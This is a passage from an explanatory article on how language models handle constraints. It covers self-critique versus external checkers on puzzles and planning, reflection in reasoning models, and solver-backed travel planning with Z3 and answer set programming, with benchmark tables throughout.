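| Locally constrained resampling | Logical rules on texts of limited length | A short Python function | Scoring every one-token change, and a compiled rule that may become huge |
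| SEM-CTRL | Grammar plus logical rules about the task | Logic code and a score for progress | A solver call at each step, and repeated attempts |

JSON takes the developer little work. SEM-CTRL needs someone who knows both the task and a specialist logic language, though Albinhassan and colleagues cite work in which language models write such code. Checking the rules took an average of 36 seconds per Blocksworld problem and 123 seconds on the letter tasks. In Ma and Hu's proofs, the number of legal steps grew with each line, and a model that wrote 24.7 tokens a second on a short proof wrote 5.5 on a long one.

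A larger timetable would make h hard to compute again. To enforce all-different from left to right, a finite-state machine has to keep track of which days are already taken. With three days there are eight possible sets, and with 20 there are about a million. Locally constrained resampling has the same problem, because summing the probabilities of every all-different assignment is #P-hard even when the positions are independent. A solver outside the model only has to find one timetable that works, so it doesn't need to compute that sum.

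## Graph colouring and pencil puzzles: self-checking against an outside checker

Exact correction with a mask takes a lot of computation because the mask has to allow or block each token before the rest of the output exists. Checking a finished answer takes far less. For example, a program can find the clashes in a timetable by going through it once, and the model can then try again.

Either an outside program or the model itself can check the model's answers. In self-critique, the model judges its own output and revises it. This would be very useful if it worked, because nobody would have to write the rules as code. But the model can accept a wrong answer (a missed error) or reject a correct one (a false alarm).

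### Early tests of self-correction

By 2023, several research groups had reported that language models improve when they review their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated some of these experiments. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer in writing and then answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K (school maths problems), CommonSenseQA (multiple choice) and HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts).

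Some of the earlier studies stopped the process as soon as the answer matched the answer key. Huang and colleagues ran the models with and without this use of the answer key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Reviews guided by the answer key | Two reviews without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
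| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

With the answer key, the model revises only wrong answers. On multiple-choice questions the key would help even a model that guessed, because each rejection rules out an option. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept about three quarters of its GSM8K answers, and its revisions turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. Its large drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably came from the prompt to look for problems, which can push the model towards a wrong option because the wrong options are all fairly plausible. Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the prompt with GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, and none improved accuracy.

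They found two more weaknesses in the earlier evidence. First, it did not account for the number of responses each method used. When three copies of ChatGPT debated their answers, producing nine responses in total, they got 83.0% of GSM8K right, but a majority vote among nine independent answers got 88.2%. Second, an earlier study of a constrained writing task described the task more fully in its review prompt than in its first prompt. It had reported a rise from 44.0% to 67.0% after self-correction. With a fuller first prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

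GPT-4's scores come from only 100 or 200 questions per set, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. But the drops are consistent, and large gains appeared only when the answer key was available.

### A model and a program as critics

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses problems where a short program can check any answer. In graph colouring, each point in a network gets one of a few colours, and linked points must have different colours. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, as in 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. The paper also uses the block-stacking task Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, a version that gives the actions obscure names.

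GPT-4 proposed an answer, and a critic either accepted it or rejected it with comments. The next prompt contained all the earlier attempts and comments, and the process ran for up to 15 rounds. The critic was either GPT-4 itself, in a separate query, or a program. In a third arrangement, GPT-4 received the original prompt repeatedly, without feedback, until the program accepted an answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

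| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program says only "wrong" | Program names the first error | 15 attempts, no feedback | 25 attempts, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

Self-critique made GPT-4's results worse on three of the four problems, while the outside checker improved results on all four. Most of that improvement remained when GPT-4 received no feedback and kept guessing, though the checker was still needed to recognize a correct guess. Taking the most common of 15 answers, without the checker, barely changed the scores.

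Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, but in their Blocksworld tests, naming the first failed action raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above what 25 blind attempts achieved. A plan works up to its first failed action, so this feedback may show the model how much of the plan to keep, whereas in graph colouring, repairing one clash can easily create another.

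The researchers also tested GPT-4's verdicts separately.

| Problem | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 213 of 1,029 (21%) | 320 of 3,071 (10%) |
| Graph colouring | 113 of 118 (96%) | 25 of 382 (7%) |
| Blocksworld | 24 of 155 (15%) | 64 of 345 (19%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 100 of 103 (97%) | 2 of 397 (0.5%) |

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colourings were right 72.4% of the time, whereas a critic that rejected everything would have scored 76.4%. Suppose GPT-4 proposes 1,000 colourings and 160 are correct, in line with its success rate on a single attempt. At the rates in the table, it accepts about 7 of the correct ones and 55 of the 840 wrong ones. Only 11% of the accepted colourings are then correct, compared with 16% of all the proposals, so its approval is weak evidence that a colouring is wrong.

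A critic helps only if it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In Blocksworld, the only problem where self-critique raised the score, GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones.

### Easier to check, but for whom?

Many people expected self-critique to work because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Complexity theory supports this for algorithms. Graph colouring, like SAT, is in NP, so an algorithm can check a solution quickly but may be slow to find one.

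That comparison applies to the best program for each job. A language model uses the same network for both, and how well it does each depends on what it has learned and how much it writes before it answers. Stechly and colleagues go further and argue that a task's complexity is irrelevant to the extent that the model retrieves something similar from its training instead of calculating.

Even without that argument, small reading errors are enough to make a bad checker. One of the paper's networks has 14 points and 17 links. Suppose a model reads each link correctly 95% of the time, and every misreading makes it report a clash that isn't there. A correct colouring then passes only if all 17 readings are right, which happens 42% of the time. A wrong colouring fails if the model reports any clash, real or imaginary. So a slightly inaccurate checker produces many false alarms and few missed errors,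 as GPT-4 did. GPT-4's typical mistake was to claim that a link joined two points of the same colour when none did.

Writing out the check can help. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step before its verdict, its false alarms in the Game of 24 fell from 21% to 4% and its missed errors from 10% to 0.2%. With this critic, the system solved 32% of the problems instead of 3%, close to the 38% it solved with the program. The written checks used 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, however, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of correct answers, and the system solved none of the problems.

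Checking an unfinished answer can be as hard as solving the problem, even for a program, because it means recognizing dead ends. In *FINEREASON*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave models 500 positions from each of four kinds of puzzle and asked whether each position could still lead to a solution. On Sudoku, GPT-4o answered correctly 52.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, and recognized only 6.4% of the dead ends. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1 answered correctly 81.0% of the time and recognized 73.2% of them. On graph colouring, GPT-4o scored 56.4% and o1 scored 94.6%.

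The models also had to choose the next move after being told whether the position was a dead end. Most were much better at continuing from a good position than at undoing a move in a bad one. Chen, Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because language models generate text forwards. But o1 chose the right move in 70.2% of the Sudoku positions, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o, so training can reduce the weakness without changing the order in which a model generates text.

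Reasoning models can still be poor at detecting their own mistakes. *RiddleBench* (Halder, Saji and colleagues, 2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ 32B its own faulty solutions to puzzles about seating, family relations and sequences. The model called the reasoning faulty in 17.3% of trials and sound in 67.7%. In the rest, it reached its 8,192-token limit before giving a verdict. When the faulty solutions came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, it found the fault in 44.1% of trials.

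Halder and colleagues attribute the difference to a bias towards the model's own conclusions. A simpler possible explanation is that the model lacks what it needs to spot errors in puzzles it has just failed to solve, whereas it could have solved some of the puzzles that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. The test also contained no sound solutions, so a model that called every solution faulty would have had a perfect score. The figures therefore measure missed errors but not false alarms.

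### Doubts and restarts in reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, rewarding final answers that a program verifies as correct. Text that catches a mistake makes a reward more likely, so the models learn to question their own steps, repeat calculations and start again as they write an answer, without being prompted.

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often self-checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another language model mark every point where a possible final answer appeared. They counted the text between one such point and the next as one reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made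 up 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

These figures understate the value of self-checking. Many reflections follow a correct answer, so there is nothing to repair. The count also starts at the first complete answer, so it leaves out doubts the model raised and resolved while working through intermediate steps. Most of the useful checking may happen before that answer. *FoE* (2026) reports that genuine corrections are common within a model's first solution but rare in the solutions it writes afterwards. In those later solutions, 64.2% of the responses to an error were fake corrections, which change the wording but keep the faulty logic, and in another 31.1% the model refused to correct the error.

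Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary models on worked solutions cut off after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. All the training sets had the same number of tokens. Models trained on solutions with six answers scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3. Training on text full of rechecking therefore seems to help mainly by teaching the model to get the answer right the first time.

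Several 2026 studies suggest that continued reflection can do harm. *Thinking Past the Answer* tested what a model would answer at successive points in its reasoning, and found that once the model had reached the correct answer, the chance that it would still give that answer fell quickly as the reasoning went on. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* tracked the chance of success over repeated rounds of reflection on problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The chance jumped for some solutions and stayed flat or fell for others. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* reports that models rarely change approach in the middle of a solution, and that solutions with such a change are less often correct. That correlation is hard to interpret, because a model may change its approach mainly when the first one is already failing.

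An open-ended task gave similar results. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models had to come up with test questions that followed certain rules, and they improved after reflecting on their failures. But 85% of 567 reflection attempts repeated the original kind of failure. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini mentioned the rule against copying existing questions and then chose an existing question. On average, reasoning models gained 3.6 percentage points from reflection and the other models gained 11.1, a difference of less than a third of a question in a set of four.

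### When a second look pays

Whether reflection raises accuracy depends on how often it repairs wrong answers, how often it spoils right ones and how many answers were right to begin with. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong ones that reflection repairs and D the share of right ones that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × R − p × D

This is positive when p is below R ÷ (R + D). A model that is usually right can therefore lose accuracy by reflecting, even if it is more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right answer to a wrong one.

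Two recent studies give all three numbers. *AhaPro* (2026) uses 400 rebus puzzles, in which pictures and letters stand for words, and compares the first and last answers in each model's reasoning. *REIN* (2026) trains a model both to reflect and to decline to answer when its reasoning looks unreliable. The last column applies the formula to their rates, as percentages.

| Model | First answers right | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Reflection helps if first accuracy is below |
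|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, rebus puzzles | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, rebus puzzles | 4.5 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Kimi K2.6, rebus puzzles | 29.2 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 42 |
| Model trained with REIN | 76.7 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 92 |

GPT-5.6 Sol more than tripled its accuracy by reflecting, to 15.9%. It didn't change any right answers to wrong ones, but this means little because it had so few right answers to start with. Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.2 points. The model trained with REIN corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong, a much better balance than GPT-3.5 had in 2023.

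R and D vary with the question. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that on easy HotpotQA questions, reflection helped only when most, but not all, of a model's sampled answers were wrong. On hard questions, it did harm only when all the answers were already right. This is difficult for a user to apply because the model would have to identify which case it is in, and its ability to do that is in doubt.

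Reinforcement learning has made self-critique more useful than it was in 2023. But even in the best of these results, the model fails to correct almost nine in ten of its wrong answers, and most of reasoning models' gains come from the work they do before they first commit to an answer.

### Pencil puzzles with and without a checker

Pencil puzzles are logic puzzles on a grid, such as Sudoku. In Light Up, the player places lamps so that every open cell is lit and no lamp shines on another. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 models from 11 companies on 300 pencil puzzles, 15 from each of 20 types. A SAT-based solver had confirmed that each puzzle has exactly one solution. People rarely publish the solutions online, so the models probably hadn't memorized them.

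In direct mode, the model writes all its moves in a single reply. In checker mode, it makes moves step by step and sees the updated board after each one. It can run a program that checks the board and reports a broken rule, such as two shaded cells touching, and its location. The model can also clear the board and start over. If it stops early, the software prompts it to continue until it solves the puzzle, gives up or reaches 5,000 moves.

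GPT-5.2 lets users choose how much reasoning it does. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Reasoning effort | Direct mode (300 puzzles) | Checker mode (30 puzzles, except as marked) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| Low | 2.3 | 10.0 |
| Medium | 9.3 | 23.3 |
| High | 20.7 | 36.7 |
| Maximum | 27.0 | 56.0 (84 puzzles) |

Written reasoning helped greatly, as it did for GPT-5.4 on the logic grids. In direct mode, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at maximum reasoning effort as it did without reasoning.

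The two columns cover different puzzles. Most models tried the checker on 30 puzzles from only four types, while the three strongest tried it on 84 from all 20 types. A fair comparison needs the same puzzles in both modes:

| Model | Puzzles compared | Direct mode | Checker mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, maximum effort | 84 | 20.2 | 56.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 84 | 28.6 | 33.3 |
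| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 30 | 0.0 | 30.0 |

In direct mode, Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking solved one puzzle (0.3%) from the full set of 300. With the checker, it solved 9 of the 30. But GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved none of the same 30 puzzles even with the checker, so feedback about mistakes is not enough if the model can't use it.

Another limitation is that the checker reports only rules the board already breaks. It doesn't warn the model when a board that breaks no rules can no longer be solved, so the model has to discover this by playing on and then decide how far to go back. Half of all attempts in checker mode took more than 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the announcement by Waugh's company, describes a puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved after 214 calls to the software and 62 restarts.

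Models solved puzzles of three of the 20 types only in checker mode, and about half of the individual puzzles were not solved by any model in either mode. The number of required moves explained only 9% of the variation in success rates, whereas how well a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 38.5%. Solutions with a repeating pattern compress well, and a model that has found part of the pattern can continue it.

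All the models date from before March 2026. In direct mode at medium effort, scores rose from 6.0% for GPT-5 to 7.7% for GPT-5.1 and 9.3% for GPT-5.2, so newer models would probably do better, as they did on ZebraLogic.

### How much of the gain came from the checker?

Many attempts ended in a technical failure, usually a time-out, and the success rates count these as unsolved.

| Model and mode | Solved | Not solved | Failed runs | Cost per attempt |
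|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 maximum, direct | 81 | 87 | 132 | $3.76 |
| GPT-5.2 maximum, checker | 47 | 8 | 29 | $9.74 |
| Opus 4.6 with thinking, direct | 82 | 207 | 11 | $3.18 |
| Opus 4.6 with thinking, checker | 28 | 23 | 33 | $6.24 |
| Opus 4.6 without thinking, direct | 1 | 299 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Opus 4.6 without thinking, checker | 9 | 1 | 20 | $10.89 |

In direct mode, 44% of GPT-5.2's requests at maximum effort failed (the paper's text gives 35%, but its full results list 132 of 300). Waugh found that all these failures came after one to four hours and suspects a limit on how long a single request can run. Checker mode splits the work into many shorter requests, so part of GPT-5.2's gain may come from avoiding that limit. Among the runs that finished, it solved 48% in direct mode and 85% in checker mode. These figures cover different sets of puzzles and exclude the longest runs,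 which were probably on the hardest puzzles.

The failures matter even more for Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking. Only ten of its 30 runs with the checker finished, and it solved the puzzle in nine of those ten. Its 30% success rate could therefore be well below what it can do. The estimate is also very uncertain, since nine successes in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 48%.

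Checker mode gives the model error messages, an up-to-date picture of the board, room to write between moves and unlimited restarts. Claude Opus 4.6 spent an average of $10.89 per attempt with the checker, which would have paid for more than 200 direct replies. If each reply had a 1 in 300 chance of solving the puzzle, 200 replies would include at least one correct solution for about half of all puzzles. The real chance surely differs a lot between puzzles, and a single success is too little data for a reliable estimate. Still, a program that picked out a correct solution from 200 replies written without feedback might explain a good part of the 30%.

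Stechly and colleagues included this comparison, and on three of their four problems blind guessing did as well as feedback. Waugh's experiment has no such control. It shows that a model with a checker and plenty of time solves many more puzzles than the same model with a single reply, but not how much the error messages contributed.

### Pairing a model with sound checkers

Stechly and colleagues recommend a design called LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and others had proposed earlier. The language model generates complete answers, and one or more external checkers test them. If any checker rejects an answer, the model tries again, with or without the checker's feedback in its prompt. The system returns only answers that pass every check.

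For an exam timetable, one checker could test the room sizes and another could look for clashes, each in a few lines of code. These checkers guarantee only that the timetable follows the rules someone has written down. If nobody wrote a rule about public holidays, the system may schedule an exam on one and approve the timetable.

How soon this process succeeds depends on the model's chance p of producing a valid answer to the problem in hand. If attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the chance of success within k attempts is

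1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the average number of attempts needed is 1/p. Any p above zero eventually leads to success, but a p of one in a million takes a million attempts on average. If p is zero, the loop never succeeds.

An average success rate can overstate how much repeated attempts will help. GPT-4 coloured 16% of the networks correctly in one attempt. If it had a 16% chance on every network, it would have solved 93% of them within 15 attempts, but it solved only 40%, and ten more attempts added just four percentage points. Evidently it had a good chance on some networks and almost none on others. GPT-4 and the checker did better on the Game of 24, solving 70% of problems with 150 attempts at each. Tree of Thoughts, a more elaborate method in which GPT-4 proposes and rates intermediate steps, reportedly solved 74% at about the same cost.

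Feedback can speed up the process by raising p on the next attempt, as it did in Blocksworld. It does little for a model that hasn't learned to use it, like the 8-billion-parameter Llama that barely gained when a program listed every clue it had broken. Attempts also have to differ, and a model that always picks the most probable token will give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

If a checker wrongly rejects half of all valid answers, the loop takes twice as long on average, but the answers it delivers are still valid. Accepting invalid answers is far more damaging, especially on hard problems. Suppose that 1% of a model's attempts are valid, and the checker accepts all of these and 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 valid answers and 99 invalid ones, so an accepted answer has only about a 50% chance of being valid, even though 99% of the checker's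 verdicts are right. This is why LLM-Modulo calls for sound checkers, which never accept a wrong answer, and why a language model that is only a good judge is a poor substitute when valid answers are rare.

Even a perfect checker can't show that a problem has no solution. If the rules for a timetable contradict one another, the model keeps proposing timetables and the checker keeps rejecting them until the budget runs out. The user can't tell whether no valid timetable exists or the model just failed to find one.

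## Travel plans: handing the constraints to a solver

A solver can prove that no valid answer exists, which repeated guessing and checking can't do. But the solver needs the rules in a formal language, and people describe what they want in ordinary sentences. A language model can translate the request, leave the search to the solver and explain the result. Travel planning is a common test of this because even a short trip involves many choices that depend on each other.

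Suppose Dana wants to go away for at least two nights and spend no more than $400. An outbound flight costs $180 on Friday or $90 on Saturday, and a return flight costs $120 on Sunday or $80 on Monday. The Harbour hotel charges $60 a night but only takes bookings of three nights or more. The Station hotel charges $110 a night and has no minimum.

Picking the cheapest option each time means leaving on Saturday, returning on Monday and staying at the Harbour, for $290. But the Harbour won't accept a two-night booking. Leaving on Friday adds a third night and brings the total to $440. Of the eight possible combinations, only Saturday to Monday at the Station works, for $390.

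### TravelPlanner in 2024

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. In the full version, the model uses six search tools to look up flights, hotels and restaurants in a fixed database of nearly four million entries. In an easier version, the prompt names the cities and supplies all the necessary information.

A program then checks the plan against two groups of rules. The hard constraints are the user's stated wishes, such as the budget, the room type or a refusal to fly. The eight commonsense constraints are rules that the request doesn't mention, such as that every hotel must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights. A plan passes only if it satisfies every constraint. Graduate students wrote a valid plan for every request, and the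 researchers used the costs of those plans to reset the budgets, so the budgets left little slack.

GPT-4-Turbo passed 0.6% of the 1,000 test requests when it had to search for information, and 4.4% when the prompt supplied it. With the information supplied, its plans satisfied 80.6% of the individual commonsense checks, but only 15.2% of plans satisfied all eight. It did worst on budgets and minimum stays, which depend on the whole trip. Even on the easiest requests, it met each of these only 37.4% of the time. Those requests have nine checks, and multiplying the nine pass rates gives 4.9%, not far from the actual overall rate of 8.0%, so a planner can pass most checks and still fail almost every request.

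Xie and colleagues attribute the budget and minimum-stay failures to autoregressive generation, which they say prevents a model from exploring several possible futures. But a conventional program that greedily minimized cost failed every request, so committing to choices too early can also cause failures in planners that aren't language models.

### Better scores without a solver

Training has since removed much of the difficulty. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model that used search tools and passed 0.1% of the test requests. Fine-tuning on 1,198 successful attempts by a larger model raised this to 19.7%. Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 new requests, with rewards for passing the checks, raised it to 62.8%. The trained model still writes its plans one token at a time. The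 much larger Kimi-K2.5, without this training, passed fewer than 15%. But the rewards came from the same kinds of checks as the test, so the small model could learn the unstated rules that other models had to guess.

Filtering the options also helps. In the method proposed in *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), software removes the options that would break a constraint before the model chooses, much as a mask blocks tokens. With GPT-4o, this method scored 65.6%, the highest of the ten methods the paper compares. The lowest score was 2.2%, also with GPT-4o.

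When the prompt supplies all the information and the model gets feedback from the checks, scores can be higher still. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 90% of 50 requests and the small Qwen3-4B passed 16%. The two models identified all the user's constraints about equally often (86% and 84% of cases), so Qwen's main problem was combining the constraints, not recognizing them.

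Wizwand's *Planning on TravelPlanner (Pass@1)* lists a score of 38.7% for GPT-5-Chat answering directly, but doesn't state which version of the test was used. Stronger models still make Dana's mistake. In an example from *Planner-R1* (2025), GPT-5 booked one night at a hotel with a two-night minimum.

Newer benchmarks show the same gap between judging a trip and planning it. In *LiveGeo* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.1% on judging whether a journey was feasible, but only about 20% on most measures of the route itself. In *TREK* (2026), GPT-5.6 correctly refused 97.0% of the impossible requests, but produced a fully feasible plan for only 46.2% of the 533 solvable ones.

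### The trip as a set of formulas

For a solver, Dana's trip has three variables: the departure day d, the return day r and the hotel h. Number the days from Friday = 1 to Monday = 4, and let out(d), back(r) and price(h) stand for the listed prices. The rules are then:

1. Length: r − d ≥ 2
2. Budget: out(d) + back(r) + (r − d) × price(h) ≤ 400
3. Minimum stay: if h = Harbour, then r − d ≥ 3

A satisfiability-modulo-theories (SMT) solver, unlike a SAT solver, handles numbers and other types, so it can take these rules as they are. It returns d = 2, r = 4 and h = Station. The model can write the three rules in any order and doesn't have to work out how they interact.

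Now suppose Dana has only $350. The solver reports that no trip satisfies the rules and returns an unsatisfiable core, a set of constraints that cannot all hold together. Here the core contains all three rules, and dropping any one of them makes a trip possible:

- If Dana accepts one night, Saturday to Sunday at the Station costs $320.
- If Dana raises the budget to $390, the original trip works.
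- If the Harbour waives its minimum, Saturday to Monday there costs $290.

If Dana had also asked for breakfast and both hotels served it, the breakfast rule would not be in the core. The solver treats the three conflicting rules alike. A language model can identify the hotel's rule as one Dana can't change, explain the conflict and ask which of the other two Dana would rather relax.

Logic-LM and SatLM, two systems from 2023, popularized splitting logic questions between a language model, which writes a formal version of the problem, and a separate program, which solves it. According to *From Natural Language to Exact Cover*, Logic-LM's variant for constraint satisfaction problems does not use feedback from the solver, so it does not correct bad translations.

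*CRAFT* (2026) distinguishes two jobs a model can do in such a system. As a parser, the model fills in fields for software with a fixed set of built-in constraints. As a code generator, it writes the rules, so it can express new kinds of constraint but can also make more kinds of mistakes.

### From 4% to 94% on TravelPlanner

Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, used the model as a code generator. Their system works as follows:

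1. The model turns the request into a list of steps in ordinary language, such as "the first journey is on day 0".
2. It translates each step into Python code that looks up the data and adds constraints to Z3, an SMT solver.
3. Z3 searches for up to 30 minutes.
4. If there is no solution, the model receives the conflicting constraints, looks up more information and suggests a change. If the user agrees, the model edits the code and runs the solver again.

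The table gives percentages of the 1,000 test requests. The direct attempt had all the necessary information in its prompt.

| Method | Plans delivered | Plans that passed every check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, direct | 100 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large with solver | 69.9 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 with solver | 91.5 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 95.4 | 93.9 |

OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview passed 10.0% of the 180 validation requests on its own. Hao and colleagues also cite a 65% pass rate for o1-preview when used with LLM-Modulo's outside checkers.

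The solver system had an advantage in the comparison with direct planning. Its prompt contained three worked requests, with steps and code written by people, that showed the model how to encode the benchmark's rules. A model planning directly had to guess the commonsense rules. But the system also worked in four other domains, including routing and warehouse tasks. Given one travel example and a short description of the new task, GPT-4o with the solver found the best answer to between 72% and 100% of the problems, while GPT-4o without it never got above 4%.

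Hao and colleagues tested negotiation on 39 international trip requests that were impossible to meet as given. Simulated users either accepted every suggestion or refused to give up one thing, such as the budget or a non-stop flight. Within ten rounds, the system reached a workable trip in 78.6% of cases on average. The success rate was 63.7% without the list of conflicting constraints and 25.2% without the solver. The version without the solver also had only one round, so the solver doesn't account for the whole difference.

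The search took about 38 seconds per request on the validation set, and only 1.3% of all requests hit the time limit. Larger databases could take much longer to search.

### Logic puzzles with an answer set solver

In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) removed the hand-written examples. Their system uses answer set programming (ASP), a language for stating rules, whose solver finds the sets of facts that fit them. ASP is convenient for rules with exceptions because a program can treat a statement as false unless something establishes it. Given the rule "a hotel takes dogs unless its listing forbids them", an ASP program concludes that a hotel takes dogs if the listing doesn't mention them, and drops that conclusion if someone adds a ban. In SMT, the translator would have to state explicitly what to conclude when the listing doesn't mention dogs.

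The model is given the problem and a short guide to ASP. It writes a program, receives the solver's output, and then accepts the answer or revises the program. Ishay and Lee tested five models on 100 of the largest ZebraLogic grids and on 100 new grids from 4×4 to 12×12. The table gives the percentages solved with and without the solver. The last column covers all 1,000 problems in the study, which also included Sudoku variants, planning and rules with exceptions.

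| Model | ZebraLogic, alone | ZebraLogic, with solver | New grids, alone | New grids, with solver | Accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.7 | 96.7 | 32.3 | 97.7 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.0 | 84.3 | 20.0 | 70.3 | 8.8 |
| o4-mini | 88.7 | 95.0 | 34.0 | 76.7 | 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.0 | 97.3 | 27.7 | 75.0 | 13.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 42.0 | 69.0 | 7.0 | 37.0 | 37.3 |

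Much of the gain depended on letting the model revise its program. When o4-mini had only one chance to write the program, it solved 39% of the ZebraLogic puzzles, less than half its score without a solver. Translating a puzzle into a correct program on the first attempt can be harder for a model than solving the puzzle directly. The solver also lowered o4-mini's score on Mystery Blocksworld, the planning task with obscure names, from 81.0% to 72.7%.

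The choice of formal language matters too. Without the guide, the same models solved 72.2% of the new grids using SMT and 56.2% using ASP. Ishay and Lee think the models had seen more Z3 code in training. But on one test of rules with exceptions, SMT scored 35.8%, close to guessing, and ASP scored 92.9%.

### Correct answers to the wrong problem

A solver guarantees only that its answer fits the program. If the model leaves out the rule about the Harbour's minimum stay and asks for the cheapest trip, the solver returns the $290 weekend, which fits the program but is useless to Dana. If the model writes r − d > 2 instead of r − d ≥ 2, the solver requires three nights, finds nothing under $400 and wrongly reports that Dana's trip is impossible.

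Both kinds of error are common. Ishay and Lee classified the failures of four reasoning models across 1,200 attempts at the two sets of grids and the Sudoku variants.

| Reason for failure | One attempt at the program | With revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Program did not run | 360 | 18 |
| Solver ran out of time | 17 | 9 |
| Program had a solution, but the wrong one | 117 | 127 |
| Program had no solution | 116 | 104 |
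| Total | 610 (51%) | 258 (22%) |

Revision almost eliminated programs that wouldn't run, but hardly changed the number of programs that stated the wrong problem. On the new grids, the reasoning models left out 46 constraints without a guide, 66 with a long guide and 32 with a short one, so extra documentation can distract a model from the problem.

Only the model checks that the program matches the request, so this step has the weaknesses of self-critique. Those weaknesses appear in the last column of the earlier table, where even Gemini 2.5 Pro's approval was wrong about one time in 20. A logic puzzle should have exactly one solution, so finding a second means that a clue is missing. This partial test doesn't work for trips, which can have many valid plans.

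In Hao and colleagues' results, the difference between the number of delivered and passing plans roughly measures silent errors. About 1.6% of the plans delivered with Claude 3 Opus broke a rule, as did about 3% of those delivered with Mistral Large. These rates are low partly because the prompt showed how to encode the rules. The ASP figures are probably a better guide for requests with an unfamiliar kind of rule.

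Some wishes have no obvious formula. If Dana asks for a relaxing weekend, someone has to decide whether that means a quiet street or fewer connections, and how many dollars each is worth. A solver can't account for a need that the model fails to identify. Meeting such needs was the main obstacle in *TREK*, which GPT-5.6 attempted as an agent. The model avoided invented facts in 94.9% of tasks and produced physically possible plans in 86.3%, but met all of the traveller's stated and implied needs in only 50.7%.

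### Optimizing without a solver

In *ConstraintBench*, Tso, Schmittou and colleagues (2026) tested how well models find the best answer by themselves. They wrote 200 business problems in ten areas and used Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, to find a provably best solution to each. The six models, all from early 2026 or before, could reason at length before answering but had no code or feedback. An answer is feasible if it breaks no constraint, and optimal if it is also within 0.1% of Gurobi's result.

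GPT-5.2-pro did best, with 65.0% feasible and 30.5% optimal. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the lowest share of feasible answers, 44.5%, and 8.5% of its answers were optimal. The averages across the six models varied enormously by type of problem:

| Problem | Feasible (%) | Optimal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which facilities to open | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Production quantities | 83.3 | 56.7 |
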